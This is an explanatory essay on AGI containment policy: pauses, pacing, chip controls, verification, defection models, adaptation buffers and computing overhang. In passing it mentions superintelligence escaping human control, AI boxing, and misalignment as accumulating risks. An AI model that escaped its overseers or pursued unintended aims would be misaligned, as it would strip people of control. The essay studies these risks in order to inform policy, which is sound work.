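# Can AGI development be contained, and does trying to contain it breed complacency?

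## What containing AGI development means, and the three claims in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Several companies are trying to build one or both. Some people fear this could lead to systems that slip out of human control, terrorists who design a pathogen with AI's help, and states that go to war over the lead. Containment is policy that stops or slows the development of advanced AI, or restricts who can develop it. People disagree about whether any such policy can work, and about whether a policy that fails leaves the world worse off than no policy would have.

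Writers on AI safety sometimes use "containment" to mean locking a single AI system inside a secure computer. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) call this confinement, or "AI boxing", in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, their survey of the field's proposals. Confinement limits what a finished system can do, whereas containment in the policy sense concerns who, if anyone, builds the system.

### Forms of containment

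A permanent halt is the most demanding form of containment, because every state able to develop AI beyond a set level of capability would have to refrain indefinitely. A temporary pause requires the same restraint until a set date or until a condition is met. The two can differ little in practice, since a pause that depends on a demonstration that superintelligence would be safe continues for as long as nobody produces one.

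Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without stopping it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes a conditional version. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Pacing would begin only if developers crossed a threshold. Incentives would then steer computing power and staff towards other work, such as running existing models and building applications on them.

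Containment can also restrict only particular actors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep weaponizable AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that make up the best models, and getting companies to build in safeguards against malicious use. In the wider dispute, "rogue actors" covers any state, company or group that develops or uses restricted AI despite the rules. In the most extreme version of this approach, only one builder has permission. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses one such scenario, in which the US government takes direct control of the country's AGI development.

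Any of these policies can be partial, leaving out some actors or some routes to the technology. Partial containment delays or narrows development but does not prevent it.

### What building a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer starts with a program that contains a vast number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the program and gradually adjust the weights so that its predictions improve. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. The computing power used in this process is called compute and is usually measured in arithmetic operations. Five ingredients matter for containment, and some are much easier to keep from spreading than others.

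The specialised chips that do the arithmetic are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few places, above all Taiwan, can make the best of them. Well before the present boom, the essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in computing hardware depended on a few expensive factories, which regulators could easily target. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise this argument. Control over chips weakens when people smuggle them, another country learns to make them, or a developer finds a way to use fewer.

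A data-centre cluster for training a frontier model may hold hundreds of thousands of chips, which makes it hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that satellites would easily spot a government compound built for such training. But identifying a cluster's owner may not reveal who is using it, because cloud companies rent out computing power and a restricted developer could be one of their customers.

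Algorithms are the methods of training, which cover how to arrange the program, what data to feed it, in what order, and with what rewards. Because they are ideas, they can spread anywhere through published papers or departing employees. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, so progress in algorithms gradually weakens control over hardware.

Skilled people turn the other ingredients into a working model. A government can restrict whom they work for, but they move between firms and countries and take their knowledge with them. If they believe in a rule, they can also help enforce it by reporting colleagues who break it.

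The trained weights are the last thing to contain, and they are stored as a very large file. Anyone who has the file can run the model without having paid to train it. A thief needs to succeed only once, and a company that publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, cannot recall the copies. Even when a developer keeps its weights secret, outsiders can reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the stronger one's outputs.

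### The three arguments

The infeasibility argument starts from the ease with which most of those ingredients travel.

1. Advanced AI promises so much military and economic advantage that some state, company or group will pursue it whatever the rules.
2. The means of building it spread, as costs fall, researchers publish, and people copy or steal weights.
3. Inspectors cannot reliably find a hidden project, or governments cannot stop the ones they find.
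4. One successful defector is enough to defeat the purpose of the policy.
5. Therefore containment fails.

Much depends on premise 4. It looks right if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, since even one may be too many. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point when they write that any solution has to make most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, either safe or unable to do much damage. The premise looks weaker if the danger is misuse by ordinary criminals and terrorists. Ten groups with a dangerous tool for one year are a smaller problem than a thousand groups with it for ten years, so a policy that limits access imperfectly can still reduce the harm.

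Defenders of partial containment build on that observation. Their time-buying argument concedes that restrictions leak.

1. A leaky restriction still raises costs and shuts out some actors, so a dangerous capability arrives later, or spreads later, than it would have.
2. People can use the delay for protective work, such as safety research, better defences and new institutions.
3. They will in fact do enough of that work to outweigh what the restriction costs, including benefits postponed and ground lost to less careful developers.
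4. Therefore partial containment is worth having even though it does not prevent the capability.

The lulling argument is about the people who rely on the restriction.

1. A restriction can look effective when it is not.
2. Decision-makers who trust it watch less closely and prepare less than they would have done without it.
3. The capability arrives anyway, and the lost preparation outweighs any delay.
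4. Therefore an ineffective restriction can be worse than none.

The time-buying and lulling arguments both depend on what people do with the time. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in four years if governments did nothing, and a leaky restriction delays it to five. If people prepare at a steady rate, the restriction leaves them better prepared only if their yearly effort stays above four-fifths of what it would otherwise have been. More generally, let *T* be the years until arrival without the policy, *D* the delay the policy adds, and *r* and *r′* the yearly preparation without and with it. The policy leaves people better prepared when *r′*(*T* + *D*) > *rT*, so a proportional fall in effort greater than *D*/(*T* + *D*) leaves them worse prepared.

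If *D* is zero, the restriction causes no delay and the time-buying argument fails. The lulling argument is then easier to make, because any drop in effort leaves people worse prepared than they would have been without the restriction. Someone can therefore consistently reject the first argument and accept the second. But if a restriction frightens people into working harder, or pays for inspectors who notice problems, then *r′* exceeds *r* and the policy does some good even with no delay.

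Real preparation does not proceed at a steady rate. Work on a threat that testers can already study in a frontier model is probably worth more than work on guesses about it, which would make the late months of a delay more valuable than the early ones. But the sum still shows that settling the matter would take evidence of how long the delay lasts and how much effort changes with it.

### The dispute from Butler to Suleyman

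The idea of containing machines is much older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a Christchurch newspaper printed in June 1863, Samuel Butler described machinery as a new kingdom of life that was evolving fast and would in time rule over people. He called for "war to the death" against every machine. He foresaw the objection that this was impossible, and replied that if people cannot destroy their machines, their servitude has already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, and his reply doesn't show that a ban would work. But Butler treats infeasibility as part of the danger, while most later writers have treated it as a reason to drop the subject.

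Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the proposal in earnest in *Wired* magazine and called it relinquishment. He wanted to give up developing technologies that are too dangerous, particularly in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected two alternatives because he thought escaping to other planets would leave most people behind, and defensive shields would take too long and be about as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which he attributed to a recognition that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but very little effort to copy.

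Joy accepted that knowledge spreads easily, a premise his opponents would use against him. Ideas, he wrote, don't need to be mined or refined like uranium, and people can copy them freely. He saw this as a reason to stop before the knowledge existed. He also acknowledged the difficulty of verification, or checking that parties to an agreement are keeping it. He thought verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear technology divides fairly well into civilian and military uses, but the technologies that worried him do not, so inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

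The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered within months in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that broad bans would drive the work underground, where ethics and regulation could not constrain it, and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He did support "fine-grained" relinquishment, and gave the example of a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment but would carry on with the rest of their field.

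Kurzweil's test case was computer viruses, which had prompted people to develop defences. He put the damage from viruses at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers. He added that the response had been fairly relaxed because viruses seldom kill anyone, and that a lethal threat would provoke a far more intense one. This bears on the lulling argument, although Kurzweil did not make the connection. If effort depends on perceived danger, a restriction that reduces the perceived danger but not the real danger should also reduce the effort.

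Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, recounts that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades, and that one of them, ETC, went on to demand a moratorium on nanotechnology research. Hughes opposed relinquishing AGI. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, he argued that outlawing a technology only makes it move to other countries. He also thought that giving up biological weapons was a poor precedent, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology along with them, and AGI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous kinds. He favoured ordinary regulation through state agencies and international cooperation.

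In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis went further and called regulation infeasible as well. He argued that AI is so central to modern military power that holding it back would "empower the worst nations on earth", and that governments would do better to fund safe AI. He and the economist James Miller stressed that AGI work could easily be hidden, because they believed it needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons do. Miller concluded that most nations would probably break a treaty, since each could do so undetected.

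In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation and opposed relinquishment, though they expected regulation to be difficult. International cooperation has a poor record on disarmament and climate, a single holdout might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and limits in one country might tempt others to speed up. Developers who see the rules as a nuisance may also follow only the letter of them. In favour of regulation, the two noted that states have successfully regulated many technologies internationally, and that an AGI arms race is among the worst outcomes they could imagine.

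Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that relinquishment has the same problems to a greater degree. They found no case of people permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology, and no theoretical reason to expect one. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had cited as precedents that China gave up seafaring and Japan gave up firearms. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. McKibben had also cited the pesticide DDT and the ozone-destroying CFCs, but these had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. Even Anthony Berglas, who had proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, told them that he no longer believed it could work.

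The two verdicts are closer than they look. The survey's category of regulation includes review boards with the power to ban research projects, and a proposed treaty that would require states to regulate research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once experts agreed there was a reasonable level of concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected permanently giving up the technology as unworkable, but they supported regulation, which by their definition can include a temporary pause, though they did not know which kind would work best. They also doubted that AGI work would be so easy to hide, because leading research tends to need large investments that somebody might notice. That doubt has held up better than the claim that the work is easy to hide, at least at the frontier, where a training cluster now fills a very large building.

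Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, popularized the word "containment" in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He uses it broadly to mean the ability to control technologies and, if necessary, shut them down. He finds little evidence in the history of general-purpose technologies that containment can succeed, but he argues that people must find a way to make it succeed. Like Joy, he accepts most of the evidence that containment is infeasible but rejects the conclusion that nothing is worth trying.

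### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A policy with a frontier target aims at whatever systems are the most capable at the time. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims to keep a particular level of AI ability away from certain actors, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Much of the older debate doesn't make this distinction and treats AGI as one thing that a policy either holds back or fails to hold back.

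The distinction matters because the cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls steeply once someone has reached it. The rising cost keeps the number of organisations that can train the best models small enough for a government to watch. But Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how the falling cost increases the number of actors who would find the capability worth acquiring.

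She compares it with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first officials would only have to track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. The verdict on a policy also depends largely on its goal. Export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of players who can build a frontier cluster.

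AGI would move from one side of this line to the other once somebody built it. Until then, it is at or beyond the frontier, and restrictions on the largest clusters can affect its development. Afterwards, it is a fixed level of capability that costs less to copy every year. A permanent halt would face the same difficulty even if nobody ever built AGI, because better algorithms would keep lowering the compute needed to build it. The halt would have to keep reducing the permitted amount of compute or cover research on algorithms too. A pause of a few years avoids most of this difficulty, so infeasibility is a much stronger objection to permanent containment than to a temporary pause.

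Politicians have recently taken up the strongest forms of containment. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for superintelligence to be prohibited until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus on its safety. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit its development, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. Some people in the AI industry also called for pacing that year. No government has enacted a ban on developing superintelligence.

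Those who think an international limit could hold tend to argue that hardware can be controlled and compliance can be inspected. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, concedes that limiting the abilities of unpredictable software worldwide looks virtually impossible, but argues that the compute behind it is far easier to control. His plan requires the United States and China each to decide independently against building superintelligence, and then to accept hard limits with strong verification. Other researchers have designed a treaty to halt development on similar grounds. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes using records that companies already keep to verify a slowdown. Inspectors could read the logs of experiments and computing jobs, question staff and examine the hardware on site.

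Steven Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that containment can rely so heavily on inspection. He considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country. But he is more doubtful about regulating the development of more capable systems at the global frontier, partly because verification there differs fundamentally from verification under earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

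Hendrycks and colleagues are harder to place because they object to restraint that depends on consent but support other ways of restricting who develops advanced AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same hazardous abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Yet they are confident about denying AI to terrorists. Among the great powers, they rely on the threat of sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, to deter any state from a bid for dominance.

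Toner holds a version of the time-buying position. She opposes indefinite attempts to stop the spread of AI that could be misused, but supports limited delays that lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer. This is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people can build defences. Many people who say they favour nonproliferation tell her, when pressed, that they want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She limits this argument to misuse, and is much less hopeful that societies could adapt as they went along to systems that escape human control.

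The lulling argument tends to appear as a warning attached to some other proposal. Sotala and Yampolskiy give one of the clearest statements of it, though they are discussing boxing an AI system rather than restricting its development. They warn that simple confinement procedures might give research teams a false sense of security and let them feel they had done their duty, but they still recommend work on such procedures, with some caution. Toner sees a similar risk in her own proposal. She writes that readers who conclude there is plenty of time have misunderstood her, because a buffer is worth something only if governments, companies and others start large, urgent projects while it lasts.

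## What models and formal arguments say about rogue actors, falling costs and delay

A simple calculation captures most of the claim that someone will always defect. If *n* actors could build the restricted AI, and each has the same chance *p* of defecting in any one year, whatever the others do, the chance that nobody defects in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With twenty actors and a yearly chance of only 2 per cent each, the chance of at least one defection is 33 per cent in the first year and 87 per cent within five years.

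Chance of at least one defection, if each actor has a 2 per cent chance of defecting each year:

| Capable actors | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 4 | 8% | 33% | 80% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% | over 99% |

Pessimists can point out that if *p* is above zero, a defection becomes nearly certain once a restriction lasts long enough, which counts against a permanent halt. Defenders of partial containment can answer that the risk also depends on the number of actor-years, *nt*, and that policy can reduce both factors. Four actors run the same risk in five years as twenty run in one. Limiting how many actors can build frontier models therefore makes a pause of a few years much more likely to hold, even if the remaining actors are no more trustworthy than before.

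If inspectors find and stop four in five defectors, each actor's yearly chance of defecting successfully falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the chance that at least one of twenty actors succeeds within five years falls from 87 per cent to 33 per cent. The share inspectors could stop depends partly on breakout time, the time a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability.

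Nobody has measured *p*, and uncertainty about it changes the estimated risk. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent, its average is 2 per cent, but the five-year risk from twenty actors is 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if *p* is known to be 2 per cent. An eventual defection is nearly certain only if *p* is certain not to be zero.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each actor decides independently. Rival states watch each other, and a single event, such as a breakthrough in algorithms or a war over Taiwan, could tempt many of them at once. In the extreme case, where all twenty actors defect together or not at all, the chance of any defection is only 2 per cent in a year and 10 per cent in five years. The agreement would fail less often, but every actor would defect when it did, so the expected number of defectors is the same. Suspicion also weakens the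 agreement from the start, because a state that thinks its rivals are cheating has more reason to cheat.

### Why an actor would defect

*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models defection as a developer's choice rather than a fixed probability. The developer can join a regulatory scheme and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. Let *F* be the loss from a sanction such as a fine or a lost licence, *c* the chance of sanctioning a cheat, and *e* the chance of sanctioning an honest member by mistake. A developer does better by following the rules than by cheating only if (*c* − *e*) × *F* is greater than the gain from cheating.

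Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by cheating, and inspectors catch 30 per cent of cheats but wrongly punish 5 per cent of honest members. The sanction must then exceed $400 million to deter cheating. If honest membership is worth $50 million after compliance costs, a sanction above $1 billion would drive honest developers away, because the 5 per cent risk of paying it would outweigh the benefit of joining. If the rate of wrongful punishment rises to 10 per cent, both limits become $500 million, and no sanction can both deter cheats and keep honest developers in. Accurate inspection therefore does more than harsh punishment to keep *p* low.

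No regulator can fine the United States or China in this way. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* compares them to two prisoners who must each decide, without being able to talk, whether to betray the other. Each country might rush towards AGI for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. Or both might decide that the dangers of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first, which would leave room for cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

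Suppose, for example, that a state gains 10 by leading its rival and loses 10 by falling behind, and that each state that races adds an expected loss of *x* to both, through accidents and misuse. Whatever its rival does, a state that races gains 10 and loses *x* compared with holding back. If *x* is 6, both states race, and each ends up 12 worse off than if both had held back. If *x* is 11, neither wants to race. But each government acts on its own estimate of *x*, so one that thinks *x* is below 10 will race even if the true value is higher.

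Racing may also provoke rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that other states may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. This could happen even if AI could never deliver the shift in power they fear. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating restraint. This gives a government a selfish reason to hold back, although rivals would have to believe that the restraint was real.

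### How much time a higher price buys

Even if everyone follows the rules at first, a fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper every year, so more actors become able to break them. Controls on exports and computing power can raise the price again. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, argued that controls on weapons technology made weapons of mass destruction harder and more expensive to obtain, which gave other efforts more time. It conceded that the controls could not completely block the spread of these weapons.

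A simple formula gives the amount of time. Suppose that a capability costs *C* today, and let *r* now be the factor by which its cost falls each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*^*t*. An actor with a budget of *B* can afford it after ln(*C*/*B*)/ln *r* years. If a control multiplies the cost by *k*, the actor has to wait ln(*kC*/*B*)/ln *r* years instead. Subtracting the first wait from the second gives

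delay = ln *k* / ln *r*

A tenfold rise in cost gives a delay of 2.1 years if the cost falls threefold each year, but only one year if it falls tenfold. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. It adds that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. These figures imply that the cost fell by a factor *r* of about 3.2 each year.

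The delay does not depend on the budget *B*, so a control delays rich and poor groups equally if it raises the price by the same factor for both. But the delay grows only with the logarithm of that factor. At *r* = 3, a ten-year delay would require multiplying the cost by about 59,000, which no plausible export control could achieve.

Real delays may be shorter still, because a control usually raises only part of the cost. If chips make up half of the bill and a ban doubles their price, the total rises by half, which causes a delay of a little over four months at *r* = 3. Actors will also take the cheapest route available, and a higher price for chips doesn't stop someone who can steal the weights or download an open-weight model of equal ability.

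Slowing the fall in cost works better than raising the cost once. An actor who needs the cost to fall a thousandfold has to wait 6.3 years if it falls threefold each year (*r* = 3) and 10 years if it halves each year (*r* = 2). The added delay is longer for actors who need a larger fall. But such a policy would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware.

The formula doesn't apply to an actor who wants to match the frontier. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that anyone competing with rivals and attackers needs the best AI, since AI that is merely good enough will lose. Such an actor can't catch up just by waiting for prices to fall, because the frontier keeps advancing. A tenfold handicap could keep a rival state behind for as long as it lasts, but would delay a terrorist group by a year or two.

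In Sytsma's RAND model, the number of actors who acquire a capability depends on its cost. Each actor weighs the capability's value against that cost, so a control changes the decision only for those near the margin. Suppose a capability costs $5 million and a control raises this to $50 million. A group that values the capability at $1 million would not have bought it anyway, and a state that values it at $1 billion will still buy it. The control stops only the actors who value it at between $5 million and $50 million. Once the underlying cost has fallen a hundredfold, the capability is worth buying even for the first group, with the control still in place.

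As the cost of a capability falls, the number of actors who want it grows beyond the number officials will allow to have it. Officials have to deter or stop the rest, so their burden grows even if the policy stays the same. The control regime fails if that burden exceeds what it can sustain. According to Sytsma, failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Controls therefore tend to weaken on their own, but their collapse is not inevitable.

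Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. The cost of inspecting every owner of a powerful computer rises with each new owner. But if governments required companies that make custom DNA to screen what they sell, the cost would be much the same whether a hundred people or a million had a model that could help design a pathogen. Sytsma also recommends using the time gained from delay to guard the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm. Screening would help do this, and those inputs may stay scarce after the models have become common.

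The chance of a defection rises sharply if the number of capable actors grows. Suppose there are four in the first year and the number doubles every year after that. If each still has a 2 per cent yearly chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection within five years is 92 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the number stays at four. If controls delay the doubling by two years, the chance is 52 per cent. So even a control that is certain to fail eventually can greatly reduce the risk over a few years.

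### The adaptation buffer

Toner offers the fullest account of how to use such a delay. She accepts the premises of an argument common in AI safety circles: AI could soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, some people will certainly try, existing defences can't reliably stop them, and a single attack could kill millions. The argument, a version of which Hendrycks and colleagues give, concludes that the only solution is to keep dangerous models from spreading. Toner doesn't accept that conclusion, but she also criticises advocates of open models who reject it without addressing the danger that would remain.

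Her alternative, the adaptation buffer, treats frontier models as an early warning to governments of what criminals will be able to do a year or two later. One way to lengthen the buffer is to keep frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Another is to forecast dangerous abilities sooner, which starts the buffer earlier. AI companies already run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. Better forecasting gains time without restricting anyone, so it avoids the drawbacks of containment.

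Toner judged that models able to help novices create known pathogens were already close enough for work on defences to begin. She suggested some measures, while stressing that she was not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and plan for recovery from a large cyberattack. Software firms could use the best models to build defensive tools and get them into common products before attackers have similar abilities. To defend against pathogens, governments could invest in disease monitoring and in vaccines that work against many strains, and stockpile protective equipment.

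Bernardi and colleagues group these defences by where they interrupt the path from AI to harm. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to its secrets. The company can make contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, or plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful. These measures work no matter who has the model. Bernardi and colleagues see them as a complement to restrictions on AI, and warn that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. For example, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell because of speed limits and safety campaigns as well as pedestrians taking more care.

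Some people argue that restricting frontier models is enough, because whoever has the newest model can defend against attackers with last year's. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but treats it as one part of the buffer strategy. Even with a better model, someone still has to repair the systems at risk, such as a hospital's computers.

She also acknowledges limits to her argument. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats appear within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer for that ability. Some defences may also take longer to build than any realistic buffer would last.

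Her decision to leave out AI that escapes human control makes sense, because an uncontrolled superintelligence could do its damage as soon as it appears, when the buffer has only just begun. Slowing its spread after that wouldn't help. Having more time before anyone builds it could help, but a policy would have to slow frontier development to gain that time.

### Who has to wait

A buffer is useful only if it gives defenders an advantage over attackers, and withholding a model may do the opposite. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to release the weights of an AI system with both good and harmful uses. While the laboratory withholds them, sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute through theft, distillation or a foreign release. Defenders with few resources, such as the people who maintain much of the world's software, often lack those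 routes. In the baseline, adversaries find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years, so withholding the weights gives adversaries a head start.

Release may still be the worse choice. The chance that an actor has found no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the yearly rate at which actors of that kind find one. Release would add the same fraction of the model's usefulness to the actor's expected ability at that date. On Commey's baseline rates, release would add 39 per cent of the model's usefulness after one year for sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders. It would add nearly 100 per cent for opportunists, who have almost no other way to get the capability. Withholding the model therefore hinders opportunists such as petty criminals much more than sophisticated adversaries such as hostile intelligence services, which it hinders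 least.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of assumptions tested. The baseline rates are illustrative, so a laboratory can't use the model to choose a policy, but can use it to identify what it would need to find out, above all how quickly each group could get a substitute.

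Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate λ, and early access lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish in time is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 a year and defenders need six months on average, a six-month window succeeds 52 per cent of the time and a one-year window 64 per cent. Even an endless window succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Cutting the defenders' average time to three months raises the success rate of a six-month window to 74 per cent, which is more than any extension of the window could achieve at the slower speed.

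### Stored-up computing power

Critics of a pause often argue that it would create a computing overhang, a stock of computing power that developers can suddenly use for training when the pause ends. Suppose developers normally double both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year. Their effective computing power then grows fourfold each year, or 64-fold in three years. If a three-year pause stops work on algorithms and large training runs, but factories keep making chips at the same pace, developers can make an eightfold jump at once when the pause ends. Safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study, and dangerous abilities that would have appeared one by one could arrive together.

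The jump would still leave developers well short of the 64-fold increase they would have had without the pause. They would be a year and a half behind, compared with three years if there were no overhang. The overhang therefore cancels half of the delay and makes progress more abrupt, but it doesn't make advanced AI arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. That would happen only if the pause led people to build more chips or improve algorithms faster than they otherwise would. A ban on the largest training runs seems more likely to reduce demand for chips.

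Governments could make the jump smaller by limiting chip production, or spread it out by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. The form of pacing IFP describes would help less, because it steers chips towards running existing models, and developers could later switch many of them back to training. Raising the limit in steps requires everyone to keep obeying it. The overhang increases the reward for cheating, since a developer that broke the rules after three years could make the whole eightfold jump alone. So *p* may rise during a pause, which is another reason a short pause is safer than a long one.

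### Losing the lead

A pause can also let a less careful developer take the lead. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while China tries to speed up. The institute also thinks it is a mistake to treat AI like a class of weapons to count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy.

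Whether the objection succeeds depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds AGI first, a careless rival has a 20 per cent chance, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of getting there first. The overall risk is then 6.5 per cent. Pausing for safety research can cut the careful developer's own risk to 2 per cent, but it makes the rival more likely to get there first. The pause reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of doing so stays below 25 per cent. A six-month pause would probably meet that condition if the developer is two years ahead, but probably not if it is only two months ahead.

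A rival that progresses largely by copying the leader's published methods or distilling its models may also slow down during a pause, because it will have less to copy. Export controls can widen the lead further, which may make it safer for the leader to show restraint. The objection is much weaker against an agreement that binds both sides, where the danger is secret cheating instead of open competition. And if the careful developer has greatly overestimated how much safer it is than its rival, losing the lead matters less than it fears.

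### Relying on a single barrier

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing in 2026 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they say, because its core techniques are well known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the controls, and "the damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". They would prefer to spread defences across society. Their claim that AI has no bottleneck is more convincing for a fixed level of capability than for the frontier, where developers still need enormous numbers of advanced chips.

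Their main precedent is software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a superhuman scale. Defenders still gained from these tools, because they had better access to the systems and the security industry paid for much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet, and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm.

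They also fear that controls will escalate. A government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and might need to approve each release. The United States placed similar restrictions on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

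A simple example shows when the dam argument works. Suppose a society has three independent defences that each stop 60 per cent of attacks, so 6.4 per cent get through. A restriction that makes nine in ten attacks impossible cuts this to 0.64 per cent. If the restriction later breaks, the figure returns to 6.4 per cent, no worse than if the restriction had never existed. But if governments trust the restriction and build only one of the defences, 4 per cent of attacks get through while it holds and 40 per cent once it breaks. The restriction would have to hold more than 93 per cent of the time for this combination to let through fewer attacks on average than the three defences alone.

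The damage therefore comes from the failure to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. They say a breakthrough would be especially destabilising if governments had not also invested in resilience, and they allow that short restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that the US government has neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This weakens their case, because if governments neglect resilience even when they have no restrictions to rely on, a restriction may reduce preparation very little. It would do harm if it gave officials an excuse to put off work they would otherwise have done.

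### The climber argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, raise a less common worry about containment, that measures which work for a while could make the eventual harm worse. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may mean she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

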